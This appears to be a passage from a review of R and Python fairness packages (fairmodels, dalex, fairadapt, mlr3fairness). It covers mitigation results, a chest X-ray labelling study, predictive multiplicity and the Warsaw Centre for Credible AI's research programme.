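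On the Adult data, reweighting in mlr3fairness cut the gap between men's and women's true-positive rates from 7.1 percentage points to 0.5, while accuracy fell only from 84.1% to 83.5%. These figures come from cross-validation, which uses each part of the data in turn as the test set, so they are better evidence than results on training data.

The fairadapt package estimates what a person's data would have been if they had belonged to the other group. In *fairadapt*, Plečko, Bennett and Meinshausen (2024) give the example of university admissions. A man whose school results beat those of 70% of men receives the result that would beat 70% of women. The package then adjusts his test score in the same way, comparing him with people who have the same school results, and finally adjusts the outcome.

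Like the disparate impact remover, fairadapt keeps people's ranks. The remover treats each column separately, while fairadapt follows a diagram of causes that the user supplies, for example that schooling affects test scores. The user can also declare some causal routes legitimate and leave them unadjusted. The diagram has to be correct, and the protected attribute can have only two values, so the method can't handle the six ethnic groups in the COMPAS data. The method also assumes that a person would keep the same rank in the other group. Plečko and colleagues acknowledge that this can't be tested, because nobody can observe the same person as both a man and a woman.

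### Whether the gains last on new data

Wiśniewski and Biecek warn that fairness metrics measured on one dataset may not hold for another. The CRAN tutorial shows how to check fairness on a separate test set, but only for the original model. All the results in the Adult table above come from the training data.

In the mlr3fairness example, Pfisterer and colleagues tuned a reweighted model to balance accuracy and fairness. In cross-validation, the gap in true-positive rates between groups was 0.9 percentage points. On the held-out test set it was 7.1 points, the same as for the model without mitigation. They attribute this to the high variance of fairness estimates. The final training run also repeated the search for settings, with only three random tries, so the final model may have used weaker reweighting.

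Narla (2026) tested separate cutoffs on a larger scale in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applying the cutoff method from the Python toolkit Fairlearn to 21 combinations of model and data set in areas such as criminal justice, lending and education. The method narrowed the gap in approval rates in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been more than 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been less than 5 points. Correcting a model that is already nearly fair can therefore make it less fair, although this finding rests on only four cases.

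Most of the failures at the high end came from measuring groups of fewer than 30 people. In the remaining one, which is more relevant to fairmodels, a random forest predicting school results had a gap of 23.5 points between the sexes, and cutoffs chosen on its training data widened this to 36.3. When Narla chose the cutoffs on held-out data, the gap shrank to 0.7. The forest had classified every training example correctly, so its training scores were a poor guide to its scores for new pupils. The data set had only 395 pupils, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the same reversal occurred in a health survey of 15,830 people. For logistic regression and gradient boosting, held-out data gave somewhat smaller improvements. Users of fairmodels who search for a cutoff should therefore give the explainer data that the model has not seen, especially with a random forest, and keep a third set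 for the final check.

A reduction in bias measured on a proper test set may not hold if the population changes. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) examined methods that, like FairPAN, make predictions independent of the group overall. When the groups' base rates shifted, the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions grew from 2 to 19 percentage points.

Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, looked for smaller changes that would undo a correction. They generated artificial variants of well-known data sets and searched for pairs in which a method reduced the true-positive gap in one variant and increased it in the other. For separate cutoffs, they found such pairs in all but 5 of 15 combinations of model and data set. They were searching for the worst case, so this does not mean that cutoffs usually fail,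 but a bank that retrains its model on new loans should rerun the fairness check each time.

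## Other uses of the fairness check and its place in MI².AI's research

Wiśniewski and Biecek also brought the fairness check to Python in dalex, a package they wrote with three colleagues. *dalex* (Baniecki, Kretowicz and colleagues, 2020), which appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2021, presents the package as one interface for examining a finished model. R users need DALEX to explain a model and fairmodels to check its fairness, but Python users can do both with a single explainer.

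### Fairness and explanations in one Python package

Calling model_fairness() on the explainer creates a fairness object, and calling fairness_check() on that object prints a written verdict. Other calls on the same explainer show what the model relies on:

- **model_parts()** shuffles one column at a time. The more the model's performance drops, the more the model depends on that column.
- **predict_parts()** divides one person's prediction among the inputs, for example to show how much the size of the loan lowered an applicant's score.
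- **predict_profile()** changes one value for one person, keeps the rest fixed and plots how the prediction changes.

Suppose the check shows that a bank approves too few women. The explanations might show that the model depends heavily on weekly working hours, and that a typical refused applicant would get the loan if she worked 40 hours instead of 20. If more women than men work part-time, working hours are a likely source of the gap. The bank still has to decide whether they are a legitimate reason to refuse a loan.

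The package also includes Arena, a live dashboard that shows explanations and fairness plots for several models side by side. A user choosing between two models can see whether the fairer one also relies on more sensible inputs.

In an illustration in their article, Baniecki and colleagues define groups by both sex and age, such as young women and older women. This can expose differences that separate checks for sex and age miss. If a bank approves 40% of young men, 60% of older men, 60% of young women and 40% of older women, and the four groups are equally large, then the approval rate is 50% for men, women, young applicants and older applicants alike. But the ratio between the lowest and highest rates in the combined groups is 0.67, which fails the check. Each combined group is also smaller, so chance has more influence on its figures.

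Baniecki and colleagues describe no methods for reducing bias, but later versions of dalex include some, such as reweighting. Like the R package, dalex checks only group fairness. Baniecki and colleagues considered metrics for individual fairness too unsettled to include.

A search found no study in which outside researchers had audited a real classifier with the R package. Education researchers have used the Python package to look for bias in models that predict which pupils will drop out of high school and how university students will do in their courses.

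### Chest X-rays from a Kaggle contest

Members of the group, again including Wiśniewski and Biecek, presented a fairness check on medical images at a computer vision workshop in 2021. In *Prevention Is Better Than Cure*, Hryniewska, Czarnecki and colleagues (2023) examined data from a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. More than 1,300 teams competed for $50,000 by building models to locate and name abnormalities in chest X-rays. The organisers supplied 15,000 images for training and 3,000 for testing. Three radiologists had independently marked each training image, using 14 labels for abnormalities and one for "no finding".

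Seventeen radiologists took part, but they did very different amounts and kinds of work. The radiologist on Hryniewska's team then reviewed ten images that each of the 17 had marked as showing nothing abnormal.

| Radiologists | What they marked | Images on which a radiologist agreed fully with both colleagues | "No finding" labels judged wrong on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 to R7 | Three findings in total | 100% | 9 of 70 |
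| R8 to R10 | More than 6,000 images each, 95% of all findings | 46% | 5 of 30 |
| R11 to R17 | Fewer than 2,000 images each, a high share without findings | 94% | 18 of 70 |

The seven radiologists in the first row agreed that almost every image was normal, but the reviewer found overlooked abnormalities in 9 of the 70 images checked, so their perfect agreement does not show that the labels are good. Although the review reflects one person's opinion of a small sample, an overall error rate of nearly one in five is high for labels used as a model's ground truth.

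The disagreement among R8, R9 and R10 matters more, because they supplied nearly all the findings. All the radiologists had at least eight years of experience, so Hryniewska and colleagues blame unclear instructions. The label "lung opacity", for example, covers six of the other labels. Some radiologists drew one box around several abnormalities, while others drew a box around each. Some marked any aortic enlargement they saw (a widening of the body's main artery that is common in old age), while others ignored it if it was normal for the patient's age.

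Age was missing from 68% of the patient records and sex from 17%, while another 34% listed the sex as "other". Some ages were 0 or impossible, such as 238. Only a quarter of the images came with an age between 1 and 99, and 107 of those showed children, whom the organisers had meant to exclude because their anatomy differs from adults'.

### The detector's errors by age

Hryniewska and colleagues trained a neural network to find the abnormalities. It scored 18.1% on the contest's measure of accuracy, which requires a predicted box to overlap sufficiently with a radiologist's box. For the fairness check, they used an easier standard, counting a detection as correct if at least one radiologist had marked the same abnormality anywhere in the image. This turned each of the 14 abnormalities into a yes-or-no prediction, so they could apply the usual group metrics. They compared patients by age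 (under 50, 50 or over, and unknown) and, separately, by the four recorded values of sex, including "missing".

The detector had problems with predictive parity. For aortic enlargement, its precision, the share of its detections that were correct, was 0.74 in older patients and 0.13 in younger ones. A doctor who relied on it would be wrong about most of the younger patients it flagged. The ratio of the two precisions is 0.18, far below the fairmodels limit of 0.8.

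The gap could come from a difference in how common the condition is at each age, so it does not by itself show that bad data misled the detector. For example, the detector might flag 80% of people with an enlarged aorta and 10% of people without one, at every age. If 26% of older patients and 1.8% of younger patients had the condition, its precision would be 0.74 and 0.13, the same as the reported figures. Hryniewska and colleagues do not report how common the condition was in each age group, but they show that abnormalities in general were rarer among the young. The radiologists' differing views on aortic enlargement do not explain the gap. If some of them left it unmarked in older patients, correct detections in those patients would count as errors, which would make the gap smaller.

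It is also unclear how precise the figures are. The contest's test images came without labels, so the check must have used images from the labelled set. Hryniewska and colleagues do not say whether the detector had trained on those images, and they give no group sizes or confidence intervals.

### Preventing bias when collecting data

Hryniewska and colleagues argue that developers should prevent bias when they collect and label data, because complex models learn flaws in the data that are difficult to remove later. They recommend assigning images to radiologists at random, so that one radiologist's habits do not become linked to one kind of patient. They also recommend written rules for each label and an expert to check that everyone follows them, and they say radiologists should not share existing labels with each other. Zips and bra wires showed up in the images, which staff can prevent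 by asking patients to remove such clothing before the X-ray.

Their argument applies to the mitigation methods in fairmodels, which all depend on recorded data. Suppose radiologists overlook a disease more often in women than in men, while a detector finds it equally well in both. Many of the detector's correct findings in women will then count as false positives. If a user raises the women's cutoff to equalise false-positive rates, the detector will miss more disease in women, but the fairness check will show an improvement. Reweighting has the same weakness because it calculates its weights from the recorded outcomes. Users also could not apply age-specific cutoffs to the 68% of patients whose age is unknown.

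The study documents the flaws convincingly, but it does not show that preventing bias in the data works better than correcting for it later, because Hryniewska and colleagues tested neither. A proper test would compare a detector trained on relabelled images with one trained on the original images with bias mitigation, using a test set that experts had labelled carefully. Prevention is also not always possible. A bank using 20 years of loan data cannot change its past decisions, although it can record new ones better.

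### Fairness as one part of examining a model

A fairness check covers only one way a finished model can fail. A loan model might approve men and women at the same rate and still change its decision when an applicant misspells an employer's name. It might also leak private information or rely on a column that has nothing to do with repayment. The group aims to look for all of these problems. Its page *MI²RedTeam* describes a programme that examines models for explainability, fairness, security and human trust, and lists fairmodels among its tools. Red-teaming means searching for a system's weaknesses before someone else finds them.

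The group calls its approach to explanation Explanatory Model Analysis, after a 2021 textbook by Biecek and Tomasz Burzykowski. The approach combines methods that describe a model's overall behaviour with methods that explain single predictions, like those in dalex. No single plot can answer every question, so analysts use what they learn from each one to choose the next. Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek tested this process with users in 2023. According to the summary in the group's publication list, *Papers*, examining a model in an interactive sequence may improve the accuracy of people's decisions and their confidence in them.

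The red team has looked for many kinds of weakness. In 2019, members of the group tested language models on text with typing errors and found that a model could perform well on clean text without being robust to such errors. In 2024 they tested the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects in images. They checked whether changes in visual style altered the outlines, whether someone could use the model to recognise celebrities, and how well it resisted deliberate attacks. That year they also used explanations to look for flaws in the best model from a contest on estimating soil properties from aerial and satellite images, and then improved the model.

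In two studies published in 2022, Baniecki, Biecek and a colleague showed that someone can manipulate widely used model explanations by altering the data used to calculate them. The group considers this especially worrying in finance and medicine, where auditors may rely on explanations to decide whether a model is acceptable. In a 2024 review, Baniecki and Biecek also covered defences, such as training methods that make explanations more stable.

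A fairness check depends on the supplied data in the same way. Whoever runs fairness_check() chooses which people to include, and a bank that left out its most doubtful refusals could get a better result without changing its model. An outside auditor therefore needs to know where the data came from as well as the result.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two equally accurate models can make different decisions about the same person, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Cavus and Biecek (2024) studied how the preparation of training data affects it in *Investigating the Impact of Balancing, Filtering, and Complexity on Predictive Multiplicity*.

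They trained several models on each of 21 data sets and kept those whose average loss L was close to that of the best model:

L(f) ≤ L(f_best) + 0.05.

They then measured the "discrepancy", which is the largest share of cases on which any model in this set disagrees with the best one. If one alternative loan model reverses 10 of the best model's 100 decisions and another reverses 30, the discrepancy is 0.3. A second measure, "obscurity", is the average share of disagreements across all the models.

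Cavus and Biecek tested ten methods for balancing data in which one outcome is much rarer than the other. Some duplicate rare cases or delete common ones, and others create artificial cases by blending real ones. Every method increased the average disagreement. With the worst method, average discrepancy rose from 0.4 to 0.6 and obscurity from 0.1 to 0.2. Most of the methods also improved predictive performance, but deleting common cases did not improve it significantly.

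They recommend removing uninformative columns to reduce the disagreement, but their evidence is weak. In their overall test, filtered and unfiltered data did not differ significantly in discrepancy (p = 0.88) or obscurity (p = 0.78).

Resampling in fairmodels also duplicates and deletes rows, so it may have the same side effect, but Cavus and Biecek did not test it. The fairness check would not detect the problem, because it compares rates for whole groups. Two models could each approve half the men and half the women, and so pass the statistical parity check with a ratio of 1, yet approve largely different people. Whether an applicant got a loan could then depend on which of two equally good models the bank chose.

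The same effect can help a bank that wants a fairer model. If several models predict almost equally well, the bank can pick the one with the smallest differences between groups. The comparison plots in fairmodels are well suited to this.

### The Centre for Credible AI

Since 2025, Biecek has also directed a larger institution, the Centre for Credible AI at Warsaw University of Technology. It began work on 1 June, according to the university, and opened officially on 7 October. Its project page lists a grant of PLN 29,971,105 for 2025 to 2029. The money comes from European funds through the Foundation for Polish Science. The foundation's announcement, *Centre for Credible AI* (2025), gives a planned staff of more than 20 scientists and names the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin as strategic partner.

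The Centre has four research teams, which its homepage, *Decode AI*, describes as follows:

| Team | Subject |
|---|---|
| RED-XAI | Testing, explaining and controlling large models that handle text, images and structured data |
| BLUE-XAI | People's trust in language models and the models' effects on society |
| BIO-XAI | Explainable models for genomics and molecular biology |
| PHYS-XAI | Whether models' predictions obey the laws of physics |

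The Centre for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence at Warsaw University of Technology (WUT) plans to write standards for auditing AI models and to set up an observatory that monitors widely used systems. In the university's grant announcement, *PLN 30 million for the Centre for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence at WUT*, Biecek said that the Centre understood safety broadly, as both resistance to malicious attacks and built-in safeguards for proper behaviour.

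Group fairness has only a small place in this programme. None of the four team descriptions mentions it, and the project page refers to "algorithmic bias" once, in a list of risks that also includes deepfakes and misinformation. The Centre's current topics, as listed by team leader Tomasz Steifer in a March 2026 recruitment notice, *Postdoc & PhD positions at the Centre for Credible AI*, included counterfactual explanations, the internal workings of neural networks, biomedical applications and systems of several AI agents. The topic closest to fairness was computational social choice, which studies methods of collective decision-making, such as voting. The six Warsaw projects in the Centre's summer programme, *RICA Fellowships* (2026), include autism detection from home videos and stress tests of lung cancer diagnostics, but none has group fairness in its title.

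Some of these projects could still uncover unequal treatment, since a stress test of a diagnostic model may well compare groups of patients. The Centre's published audits, however, focus on how models reach their predictions. *Auditing Lung Cancer Risk Prediction Models with Generative Explanations*, which the Centre presented in February 2026, describes a method that aims to distinguish the features that cause a model's risk estimate from those merely correlated with it. The method could reveal that a model relies on an irrelevant detail of a scan, but checking whether the model's errors disproportionately affect women or younger patients would still require comparing groups, as fairmodels does.
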